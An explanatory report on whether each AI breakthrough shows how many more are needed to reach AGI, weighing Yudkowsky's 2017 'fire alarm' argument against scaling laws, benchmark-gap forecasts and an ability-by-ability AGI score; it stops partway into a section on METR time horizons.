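# Do AI breakthroughs show how many more are needed to reach advanced AI?

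## The question and the essay that posed it

In October 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, wrote in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, "After the next breakthrough, we still won't know how many more breakthroughs are needed." He meant the breakthroughs needed to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. He thought this ignorance would probably last until AGI was very near.

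Yudkowsky was writing a year and a half after AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, did not exist yet. The transformer, the network design that made them possible, was four months old, and he does not mention it.

Yudkowsky was arguing against people who held that AGI was too far off for anyone to do useful safety work on it, and that researchers could begin once some event showed it was close. He replied that no such event would come. If the next breakthrough leaves the distance to AGI as unclear as before, people who were waiting for it will have the same reason to keep waiting. He cited the Wright brothers and Enrico Fermi, who misjudged how near their own inventions were, and the trouble AI researchers had in saying what would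 stay impossible for even two years. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), which announced the essay three days later, quoted him saying that the choice is either to act despite the uncertainty or to do nothing until it is too late to help much.

### Smoke, alarms and three separate questions

The title refers to an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported it, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky thinks the groups had enough evidence, but each student was glancing at the others and didn't want to look foolish. He argues that smoke under a door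 is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm, since most alarms are false. But once the alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so leaving is no longer embarrassing. He expected no such alarm for AGI. There would be signs that it was coming, but people would always be able to argue about them.

That argument closely links three different things: the number of breakthroughs remaining between present AI and AGI, the time left until AGI, and common knowledge that AGI is near, meaning that everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it too.

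The number of missing ideas, the time left, and agreement about either are separate matters. A field might be sure that it lacks exactly one idea and then spend forty years looking for it. A forecaster might extend a trend line to a date without any list of missing ideas. A single laboratory might know both the number and the date while the rest of the world argues. The smoke experiment is about common knowledge, and does little to show that the number of missing ideas must remain unknown. This report is about that number and the time left, and considers agreement only where it gets confused with them.

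The 2017 sentence also has a weak reading and a strong one. In the weak reading, people still don't know exactly how many breakthroughs remain, but they may have learned a good deal about the number. Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that the next breakthrough would leave people in pretty much the same state of knowledge as before. He granted that some future event might change this, though he could not see how. The dispute is about the strong reading, because hardly anyone claims that a breakthrough reveals the exact number remaining.

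### Terms

Here, a breakthrough means a new idea or method that lets AI do what more effort with the old methods would not. The transformer is an example, while training the same kind of network on twice as many chips is only more effort with an old method.

AGI is an endpoint defined by ability, so a program that writes software better than any engineer but cannot learn a new office job does not qualify. Some forecasters prefer an endpoint defined by impact, transformative AI, which means AI with an effect on the world comparable to the industrial revolution's. An AGI that its makers kept switched off would not meet that definition, but a system that took over most factory and clerical work would, even if it never had an original thought.

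Two terms from probability help distinguish the weak and strong readings. A prior is the set of probabilities someone holds before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is the set they hold after taking it into account. Suppose a researcher's prior gives a 20 per cent probability each to AGI being one, two, three, four or five breakthroughs away. A breakthrough then arrives, and the result is not AGI. This rules out the case in which one was enough and leaves one fewer to go in each of the others, so the posterior is 25 per cent each for one, two, three and four. The average number of breakthroughs the researcher expects to need has fallen from 3 to 2.5, a drop of only half a breakthrough. The researcher has learned something about the number remaining but still does not know it. A different prior would give a different result, and much of the disagreement is about which prior is reasonable.

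The useful quantity for estimating the time left is the hazard rate, which is the chance that something happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. If someone thinks AGI would have a 10 per cent chance of arriving during 2030 if it had not arrived by the end of 2029, their hazard rate for 2030 is 10 per cent.

### What counts as one breakthrough

All this assumes that breakthroughs are things one can count. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a blog post about how soon the next big idea might come, has a short list of the discoveries that led to today's models, offered as "something like" the right one:

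- 1950s: neural networks, which are webs of simple connected units that learn by adjusting the strength of their connections
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with its units stacked in layers
- 2010: modern deep learning, which uses many such layers
- 2017: the transformer, and with it the large language model
- 2022: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to turn a text predictor into a chatbot
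- 2024: chain of thought and test-time compute, the basis of "reasoning models" that work through a problem at length before they answer

Someone else would draw up a different list. This one omits AlphaGo, the event Yudkowsky had in mind, and backpropagation, which caught on in the 1980s and is how nearly all these networks learn.

The entries also differ greatly in size. Astral Codex Ten treats them as an evolutionary tree, in which any two chatbots of 2026 share a recent ancestor, but a chatbot shares only a remote one with other descendants of the multi-layer perceptron. The size of a missing breakthrough can then be roughly judged by how far back the line leading to AGI branches off. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who doubts that language models lead to AGI, puts the branch after deep learning and before the transformer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic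 of the field, expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else. Both say that AI needs a new paradigm, but the paradigms they have in mind would take different amounts of work.

Such lists leave out incremental progress. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year over the past decade, meaning that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls to a third each year. That compounds to nearly 60,000-fold in ten years. The paper attributes this growth largely to many incremental changes, and only in small part to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. A bigger budget could have achieved the same as any one of the incremental changes, so none was a breakthrough by the definition above. Together, though, they made possible results that no budget could have bought at the start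 of the decade. It is therefore unclear whether to count them as no breakthroughs, one, or several hundred small ones.

People also tend to recognise a breakthrough late. The transformer was published in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and a reader that year who asked what "the next breakthrough" might be could have missed that it was already in print. An expected breakthrough can also turn out to be unnecessary. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, gave an example in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said that two years earlier, people at the company would have said an AI needed a very long context, the stretch of text it can take in at once, to remember things. Letting the model write notes to itself has instead gone "unreasonably far". Note-taking could be classed as a breakthrough or as a trick that made one unnecessary,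 and any count of the breakthroughs still needed depends on that choice.

### Where AI stood in December 2026

By December 2026, AI systems were producing research-level mathematics and doing months of engineering in days. The results Genewein and colleagues list from that year include a proof that the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force applied, can break down in finite time, and a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum speed-ups. AI also translated Bun, a software project of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them.

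GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, did well on ARC-AGI-3, a test designed to prevent systems from relying on memorisation. The test puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent in one that preserved its reasoning between requests, and it used fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels. It scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of professional and agentic work. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 had already warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

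Brockman thought AI had probably crossed the line into AGI. "I think we're there," he told reporters at the launch, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), while leaving readers to decide for themselves whether the model qualified. He was a little more guarded in Forlini's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (2026), saying it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. He said he had once expected a single great moment, but AGI had come in bits and pieces. In the Stratechery interview he would not choose one model, and said that the previous one, Astra or the next would cross most people's threshold. He was making a personal judgement about a blurry threshold. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said within days that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society points out that neither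 of them named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no generally accepted test exists.

Others date the arrival of AGI earlier or later. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI came with the first large language models, because they were general even when they were barely articulate. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already made that claim in 2023. Joscha Bach, who has worked on AGI since long before the term was fashionable, thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the entire internet first, as today's models still do.

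Demis Hassabis, then the head of Google DeepMind, had a more demanding definition of AGI than any of them. It must have all human cognitive capabilities, including the capacity to come up with something like general relativity, as well as physical skill. In January 2026 he told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, that reaching it would probably take "one or two more big breakthroughs" and five to ten years. He said AI still needed continual learning (learning from experience after training has ended), better memory, more efficient use of context, and long-term reasoning and planning. Since he listed at least four gaps but predicted only one or two breakthroughs, he evidently expected a single idea to close several of them. By October he expected AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis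 Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

The number of breakthroughs remaining is therefore zero for Agüera y Arcas, zero or very nearly so for Brockman, and was one or two for Hassabis at the start of the year. Much of this spread comes from the choice of endpoint, so a number means little unless its endpoint is stated. No amount of evidence about AI would remove that part of the spread. Brockman expects that people looking back in a couple of years will date the creation of AGI to about September 2026, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*. If he is right, the uncertainty outlasted AGI's arrival, whereas Yudkowsky supposed in 2017 that it might end shortly before. This fits the forecast that people would never agree on a sign. It supports the claim about the number less strongly, because a vague endpoint would produce the same confusion even among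 people who knew exactly what the technology could do.

Even with the endpoint fixed, there are four competing views of what a breakthrough reveals. Yudkowsky thinks the number of breakthroughs remaining stays unknown until almost the end, whatever the field discovers in the meantime. Others think each breakthrough narrows the number down, because it shows what the new method can do and which abilities are still missing. A third view is that breakthroughs mostly uncover obstacles nobody could see before, so the known list of missing pieces may grow as the field advances. The fourth view, which underlies the list of discoveries above, is that the number matters less than how fast new ideas arrive, since even a large missing piece may turn up within a few years.

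## The case that the number stays unknown until near the end

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay gives several reasons why people will not see AGI coming. One is that nobody can list the missing parts of a machine they don't know how to build, and this is the only reason strictly about the number of breakthroughs left. The others are about time. He argues that experts would feel about equally far from AGI whether it was fifty years away or two.

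### A parts list needs a design

Yudkowsky argued that to know AGI is decades away, someone would have to know which pieces of the puzzle are missing and how hard each is to find. He thought nobody was likely to know that until the puzzle was complete.

An engineer with the drawings for a bridge can tell what a half-built one still needs, but researchers have no such plan for AGI. They can list what current systems do badly, as Hassabis did. That list doesn't show how many new ideas are needed, because fixing a single weakness, such as the lack of continual learning, might take five.

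Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, takes this further in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He often hears that AGI could come at any time because the old obstacles have gone. He replies that removing obstacles isn't enough to make a bridge stand up, because somebody still has to design one that works. He allows exceptions, such as animal breeders, who get results without understanding how the animals work inside because evolution has supplied a huge stock of well-tested material to select from. Similarly, an engineer who has designed many similar gadgets can assume that the next one will work unless she spots a problem. Nobody has built anything like AGI, so its designers have no such stock to draw on.

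Benson-Tilsen also hears that AI needs just one more thing, such as memory or self-play, in which a program improves by competing against copies of itself. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, mastered several board games through self-play. Evolution arguably produced human intelligence through self-play too, but Benson-Tilsen thinks its version was far richer than AlphaZero's, so the field may still lack the kind that AGI needs. Similarly, a laboratory might publish a working form of continual learning and consider the problem solved, while the kind that AGI needs was still missing.

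This is a good argument against anyone who claims to have worked out the number, but a weaker one against someone who only estimates it, since people make useful estimates of many things they have no theory of. It is also in tension with how companies now make AI. Yudkowsky said in 2023 that nobody understands how modern systems do what they do, and that developers nudge huge grids of numbers until they "inexplicably start working" (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). If developers can make AGI that way, they might never find the theory, even afterwards, and the number could fall to zero without anyone having known what it was.

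### Why experts misjudge the distance

AGI will arrive when the best-informed people in the world work out how to build it, and hardly any forecasters are among them. Yudkowsky thinks most researchers ignore this. They go by how hard the problem seems to them, which reflects average knowledge, so they think more is missing than the people on the leading project do.

Sarah Constantin, who thought AI was further off than Yudkowsky did, replied at the time that this was technically true but not probabilistic enough. Seeing no sign of a secret breakthrough is weak evidence against one, though it doesn't rule one out. Suppose an outsider gives a 5 per cent chance that some laboratory is within a year of AGI. The outsider would notice something strange 60 per cent of the time if a laboratory were that close, and 10 per cent of the time if none were. Noticing nothing then lowers the outsider's estimate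 from 5 per cent to a little over 2 per cent. The size of the drop depends on how well laboratories keep secrets.

Yudkowsky also objected to a complaint he often saw in articles by heads of AI laboratories, that the public has no idea how hard it is to get anything to work, though he didn't dispute the difficulty. He asked people on Twitter how many years it takes before a single computer science graduate can do in a week what the whole research community can barely do with neural networks today. The most common answer was five, which sounded right to him. Work that takes experts months therefore soon becomes easy, but by then their employers are paying them to do something else that takes months, so the frontier always feels hard to the people working on it.

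Evidence should change a probability only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under another. If researchers would say "this is terribly hard" just as often when AGI is two years away as when it is fifty years away, hearing them say it shouldn't change anyone's estimate. This argument doesn't rule out other evidence, such as which tasks AI can do and how fast that list is growing, because that evidence doesn't depend on how researchers feel.

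### The two-year question

At a conference shortly before he wrote the essay, Yudkowsky watched a panel of famous AI researchers all agree that AGI was very far off, except for two who stayed quiet. In the question period, he asked the panel to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years.

After a silence, two panellists answered, much more tentatively than the panel had spoken about decades. They named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and Winograd schemas. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Programs were getting 50 to 60 per cent of these right, when guessing would get about half. The panellist who named the schemas was confident that programs would not reach 80 or 90 per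 cent within two years, whatever technique people used.

Within months a program was scoring up to 70 per cent. The forecast was still correct, because no system had reached 80 per cent when the two years ended. But before the end of 2019, a language model with extra training on similar puzzles scored about 90 per cent. Progress on the dishwasher took much longer. The makers of humanoid robots began to show them loading and emptying dishwashers unaided only in the mid-2020s, and those were the companies' own demonstrations.

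So both forecasts were right. When Yudkowsky pressed the experts to be specific, they named feats that AI did not achieve within two years, which suggests they knew something about what was out of reach. But AI achieved one feat about a year after the deadline and the other several years after that, and nothing in the panel's answers indicated which would come first. Yudkowsky's complaint was that people who can say what will be impossible in ten years should be able to readily list what will be impossible in two.

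Yudkowsky found further evidence in a survey of 352 researchers that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2017. Respondents who were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people gave a combined forecast that reached 50 per cent only after 121 years. A random subset was asked about every *task* instead, and their forecast reached 50 per cent in 44 years. Yudkowsky concluded that people were producing estimates of something they could not estimate. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap. The occupations group had already given dates for four jobs and then for one that they expected to be automated especially late, so they may have made their last answer later to be consistent. Even so, if respondents had a worked-out model of what was missing, the difference in wording would hardly have changed their forecasts by 77 years.

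### Signs that come too late

Some leading scientists had written about what would persuade them that AGI was close. In Yudkowsky's summary, they would have to see how to build it with the tools they had, find that their own work no longer felt difficult, or meet an AI that seemed smart in ways they still found magical, such as in conversation. He thought that waiting for these signs amounted to waiting for AGI itself.

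This part of the case has only partly held up. ChatGPT impressed people in conversation in late 2022, but most of them didn't conclude that AGI had arrived. Agüera y Arcas thinks it had. If he is wrong, a sign that Yudkowsky equated with AGI's arrival came years before it.

Yudkowsky also imagined what people would be saying in the last years. Sceptics would point out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a truly sensible conversation, and the heads of major laboratories would still be publishing articles that argued against alarm. In 2026 Hassabis and Brockman were instead saying that AGI was close or already here. Yudkowsky had said that he made up parts of the picture to make it concrete, so wrong details do little to weaken his argument. But if AGI really is close, he was wrong to expect that the most prominent people in the field would be among the last to say so, because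 some of them said it early.

### How its supporters hold the view now

In his TED talk, Yudkowsky's "wild guess" was that companies would produce something smarter than humanity after "zero to two more breakthroughs the size of transformers". That goal is beyond AGI, so reaching it should, if anything, take more breakthroughs than reaching AGI.

Yudkowsky's range of zero to two is narrow for a quantity he had called hard to guess. If every number from zero to nine were equally likely, the average would be 4.5 breakthroughs, compared with one if only zero, one and two were equally likely. The 2017 essay gives no range, so we can't tell how far his estimate had moved. A third breakthrough as big as the transformer, without superhuman AI, would refute his guess, but it is hard to judge how big a breakthrough is. Reasoning models appeared the year after the talk, and if they were as big a step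 as the transformer, his guess leaves at most one more.

The range also leaves open whether any breakthrough is needed, which matters more than whether the number is one or two. If none is needed, companies can reach advanced AI by enlarging and refining the systems they have, and each model should be somewhat more capable than the last. If one is missing, somebody may add it to systems that already know more and work faster than any person, and AI capabilities could then increase abruptly.

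Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. They are less definite in its online supplement than Yudkowsky was in the talk. They write in *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?* that "it isn't clear" whether language models can reach superintelligence, and that other approaches may get there soon if language models can't. They add that people used to say language models could not carry out long chains of reasoning, which the models can now do. They say in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* that nobody knows the date, and that there is a strong chance nobody will know it until it is too late for governments to act together.

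Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason for ignorance that would apply even if no ideas were missing. In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, they note that chimpanzee brains are much like human brains but about a quarter of the size, and that an observer looking only at the brains would struggle to tell which species would reach the Moon. AI might cross a similar threshold without anyone noticing beforehand. One objection is that some measures of AI have risen steadily for years. For example, the testing organisation METR tracks AI's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes half the time. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* answers that a smooth rise can have a violent result, as it does in nuclear fission. If each neutron leads to 0.98 new ones on average, a reaction shrinks to about an eighth of its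 size in a hundred rounds, whereas at 1.02 it grows about sevenfold.

Physicists know that a fission chain reaction sustains itself when each fission causes, on average, at least one more. Nobody knows the equivalent threshold for a time horizon, or whether one exists, so the comparison supports the claim that people need a theory before they can interpret the signs. But the comparison is about when advanced AI will arrive, rather than how many more breakthroughs it needs. A company might be certain that it needed no new ideas and still not know how much more computing power it needed.

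Benson-Tilsen is more sceptical that the number can be estimated. In an online discussion, he criticised timelines with two humps, in which AGI comes either within a few years or much later. Someone defended them by asking how likely it was that we were "merely two insights from AGI, as opposed to one or many". Benson-Tilsen denied that anyone could reason that way, but added that he couldn't be too confident because he had no idea how people thought they could. He thinks insights take unpredictable amounts of time to put into practice and lead to smaller innovations of their own, so the hazard rate should fall gradually if AGI fails to appear, rather than plunge after a particular year.

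Yet in *Views on when AGI comes*, he puts the chance of AGI at 3 to 10 per cent in the following 10 to 15 years and at 40 to 45 per cent in the 45 or so after that, with a median of about 2075. He says he has almost no idea how much more understanding is needed, except that the field doesn't seem to be there yet. To build a model, he would start with a mixture of Erlang distributions. An Erlang distribution describes the wait for a given number of events that arrive at random at a steady average rate. If insights came once a decade on average, the expected wait would be ten years for one and fifty for five. The mixture gives a weight to each possible number of insights needed.

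Someone who builds a timeline this way has to say how likely each number of remaining breakthroughs is, even without settling on one. Benson-Tilsen's low figure for the first 10 to 15 years only makes sense if he thinks the number is probably not zero, and he says he does, "though not super strongly". His view that nobody can know the exact number therefore still leaves room for a judgment about whether it is zero.

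### How near is "near the end"?

Yudkowsky thinks that Fermi no longer doubted nuclear energy three months before his reactor ran, because by then Fermi knew everything that was known within the project. Yudkowsky never said that nobody would see AGI coming, but he wrote that people can rarely make confident predictions about the timing of a big development more than a year or two ahead. For insiders, "near the end" therefore means between three months and two years before AGI arrives, while outsiders may get no notice.

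In 2017 almost everyone would have called two years a small part of the time remaining before advanced AI. If Hassabis's latest forecast of two to three years is right, it is now most of that time, and he is the sort of insider who might know. But until the date passes, an expert who correctly predicts when advanced AI will arrive sounds the same as one who is mistaken. Other people can't use the two-year window unless they can tell the two experts apart.

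The book's supplement instead measures the window by what people could do with it. If a treaty took five years to negotiate, three years of certain notice would be too little. By that standard, the warning could be useless even if insiders knew exactly how many breakthroughs remained.

### What people can learn before then

The essay contains evidence against its strongest claim. Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo had changed his mind "significantly". He now thought that existing techniques would probably go further towards generality than he had expected, and that human learning was easier to match. So he had learned something about the remaining distance from a breakthrough. He could consistently say that the number of breakthroughs still needed was hard to guess afterwards, but it is harder to see why the next one should leave people in "pretty much the same epistemic state" when AlphaGo had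 changed his.

Katja Grace (2021), who led the 2017 survey, was confused by the claim that things would look much the same until AGI. She expects the evidence and people's interpretations of it to keep changing until then. She also thinks that alarms of Yudkowsky's kind hardly exist for any danger, including fires, and that people usually manage without them. For example, a few scientists worried about the ozone layer before the US National Academy of Sciences backed them in 1976 and bans followed. A commenter on her essay *Beyond fire alarms* objected that Yudkowsky would probably agree that such alarms are rare, and that their rarity is the problem. Grace shows that agreement can build gradually, but neither side of this dispute says much about how many breakthroughs are still needed.

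*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025, addresses the number more directly. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, feared that AI companies would use their systems mainly for AI research, so that the outside world would feel the change suddenly. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expected continuous progress and gradual effects over decades. He said that if warning signs failed to appear, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured the right things. He thought that giving up the assumption of continuity led to bad arguments, like demanding costly preparations because aliens might land tomorrow.

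They also differed about what was missing. Cotra suspected that AI was held back by weakness in one or two abilities, noticing its own mistakes and learning without masses of data, and that much of its unreliability would go away once those reached human level. Narayanan counted about half a dozen barriers to useful AI agents, including cost, poor understanding of context, and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material that an AI reads. He said he would significantly revise his view if developers overcame all of them within a year or two, even for one application. That would give some evidence of how much work remains, even without a theory of how advanced AI will work.

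Much of the best evidence, though, is inside the companies. Narayanan said he would substantially change his views if internal records showed AI systems doing the work of team leaders, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Cotra, who had proposed that test, doubted that outsiders would get to see such records. She had also looked for a good public measure of how well AI learns from few examples, but found none. Outsiders don't know what a company has trained its model on, so when the model seems to pick up a new skill, they can't easily tell whether it already had that skill.

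## The case that breakthroughs narrow the number down

In 2025, Narayanan could list half a dozen barriers to useful AI agents because agents existed and he could watch them fail. Nobody could have made such a list by studying AlphaGo, which only played Go. It couldn't book a flight, but researchers couldn't learn from that what a flight-booking program would need. A language model will attempt almost anything people can put into words, so they can learn much more from its failures.

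Some people conclude that certain breakthroughs, especially the large language model, turn an unknown number of missing ideas into a gap that researchers can measure. In 2015 a cautious researcher might have supposed that translation, programming, common sense and school mathematics would each need its own idea. One method, with a few additions, later handled all four. This is evidence of how many problems one idea can solve, and it should have lowered most estimates of how many more ideas are needed, though it doesn't show the method's limits.

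### How a scaling law works

A language model learns by predicting text. It gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, or parameters, to raise the probability of the token that came next. Researchers measure the model's error by its loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a 10 per cent chance would have a loss of 2.30, and one that always gave it a 20 per cent chance would have a loss of 1.61.

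In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many models of different sizes and compared their losses. The results fell on smooth curves, some of which held over a range of more than ten million to one. When computation was allocated optimally, loss was proportional to the amount of computation raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the computation therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. The gains are small for the computation used but very regular, and such a regularity is called a scaling law.

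Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a more detailed one in 2022, for a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The middle term is the loss added by having a finite model, and the last is the loss added by having finite data. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Most of the avoidable loss came from a shortage of text, so the team trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on nearly five times as much text with about the same amount of computing. The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.937, and Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

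Before these results, a laboratory that spent ten times as much on a method could easily find that its results had levelled off. Afterwards, it could train small models, fit a curve and predict the loss of a large one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

This lets people test the hypothesis that the remaining number is zero. If every ability that AGI needs comes with a lower loss, no breakthroughs remain, and the question becomes how far companies have to scale and whether they can afford it. They can estimate the cost of chips and electricity much better than how long a new idea will take. The hypothesis would fail if loss stopped falling as budgets grew, or if it kept falling while some necessary ability failed to improve.

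### What the loss leaves out

A scaling law doesn't predict which abilities appear at a given loss. In 2020 OpenAI tested several sizes of GPT-3 on adding three-digit numbers. The version with 13 billion parameters got fewer than 10 per cent of the sums right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. The loss fell smoothly from one size to the next, with no jump like the one in arithmetic.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from how tests are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a mark only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 80 per cent of the time will score 11 per cent, while one that gets each right 95 per cent of the time will score 60 per cent. A test that gave credit for each token would show steady improvement instead. This makes abilities more predictable where a good test exists, but it doesn't establish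 what loss a model would need to run a research project.

Some abilities may not depend on the loss. A model whose parameters stay fixed after training won't learn a new employer's habits permanently, however well it predicts text. So a person can accept that scaling laws hold and still think AGI needs something else. To say how much else it needs, they have to look at what the models can't do.

### Benchmarks plus gaps

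Forecasters have a method for this called "benchmarks plus gaps". They choose a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that resembles the work they care about, and extrapolate to when AI will have nearly mastered the benchmark. Then they list the differences between the benchmark and the real work, and estimate how long each will take to overcome.

An early version of the argument had an endpoint short of AGI: AI that makes algorithms improve about five times as fast as they otherwise would. Its benchmark was RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR, which its proponents gave even odds that AI would master by the end of 2025. They named four main gaps between that and the endpoint: real projects take longer, give slower or vaguer feedback, and involve much larger bodies of code, and AI would also have to become much cheaper or faster than people. They allowed a few years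 to close these gaps, which put the endpoint at about the end of 2028. They said that this time was the most important part of the argument and that they were very unsure about it.

Forecasting this way lets people check the parts separately. If AI learns to handle large bodies of code but still struggles when feedback is slow, the forecaster knows which estimate to change. A researcher who said in 2017 that AGI was fifty years away had no separate estimates to check.

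The list of gaps may be incomplete. RE-Bench mostly tests whether an AI can carry out a fairly clear plan, and critics objected that AGI might need new concepts, which such tasks don't measure. Search engines greatly increased what computers could do for people, but extending the trend of their successes would not have led to a machine that thinks. Proponents replied that the boundary between new concepts and clever engineering is blurry, and that experts had repeatedly said language models would never do things that the models did a year or two later. They were willing to add "new concepts" to the list.

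That is a good reason to distrust confident claims about what language models can't do. But it doesn't help estimate how long the new entry will take. Forecasters can see how quickly AI is getting better at handling large codebases, but there is no rate of progress to measure for an idea nobody has had yet.

### A score for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) has the most systematic list of gaps so far. It defines AGI as AI that matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The definition leaves out physical skill, so its endpoint is easier to reach than the one Hassabis described. The paper takes ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points out of 100, from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built from a century of statistics on which mental abilities correlate. It measures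 these abilities in AI with tests adapted from ones for people.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
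| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The reasoning row is the best evidence here that a breakthrough can narrow down how many more are needed. Reasoning models arrived between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and the score went from 0 to 7. They did not raise the score in the storage row, which measures continual learning, so the same breakthrough also showed a problem it couldn't fix.

The paper's scores stop at GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra would probably score higher on reasoning, because Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC tests as part of reasoning and Astra did well on the latest one. Those results give little evidence about whether Astra can store new memories.

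Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, used the table to estimate how many breakthroughs remained. They divided advances into ordinary research and engineering, "standard breakthroughs" about as big as the first reasoning models, and "paradigm shifts" as big as the transformer. They thought ordinary work would probably be enough for every row except memory storage, which would need one standard breakthrough. Adam Khoja, who had worked on the definition, gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and 80 per cent by the end of 2030.

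Khoja and Hiscott had better evidence for some rows than for others. On SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models rose from 43.8 per cent to 70.8 per cent in fifteen months. People average 88.9 per cent, so it is reasonable to expect further progress of the same kind to close the gap. On IntPhys 2, which asks whether the events in a video are physically possible, the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott still expected ordinary engineering to raise these scores, since general progress tends to improve many abilities at once. LeCun thinks that understanding the physical world may need a more fundamental advance. If he is right, their count is too low, and the missing idea may be a paradigm shift. The table doesn't settle this dispute, but it does identify which ability is in question.

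The storage row is also disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that developers make up for missing long-term memory by giving a model a very large working memory and loading entire projects into it. They call this a "capability contortion" and expect it to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. But if the note-taking that Brockman praised turns out to be enough, the number of breakthroughs needed on Khoja and Hiscott's list falls from one to zero, even though the model may still score nothing for storage.

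### Why 57 per cent is not 57 per cent of the way

The total adds up test results, and its points don't represent equal amounts of work. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 points more. At that rate the score would reach 100 early in 2029, but only if storage improved, and the storage score didn't rise at all in those 29 months. A model could gain every other point and still score only 90. Hendrycks and colleagues give almost the same example and say such a model would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do.

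The equal weights are also a choice, as the paper acknowledges. If memory storage counted for half the total and the other nine abilities shared the other half, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to about 32 without any change in its abilities. If the score were that of the weakest ability, it would be 0.

The total score also doesn't measure how many breakthroughs remain, so the scores for individual abilities are more useful. GPT-5 lost 7 points on speed, which Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering could fix, and 10 on memory storage, which they thought needed a new idea.

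### A worked example with time horizons

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems because it is measured in hours of human work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this remark to criticise it.

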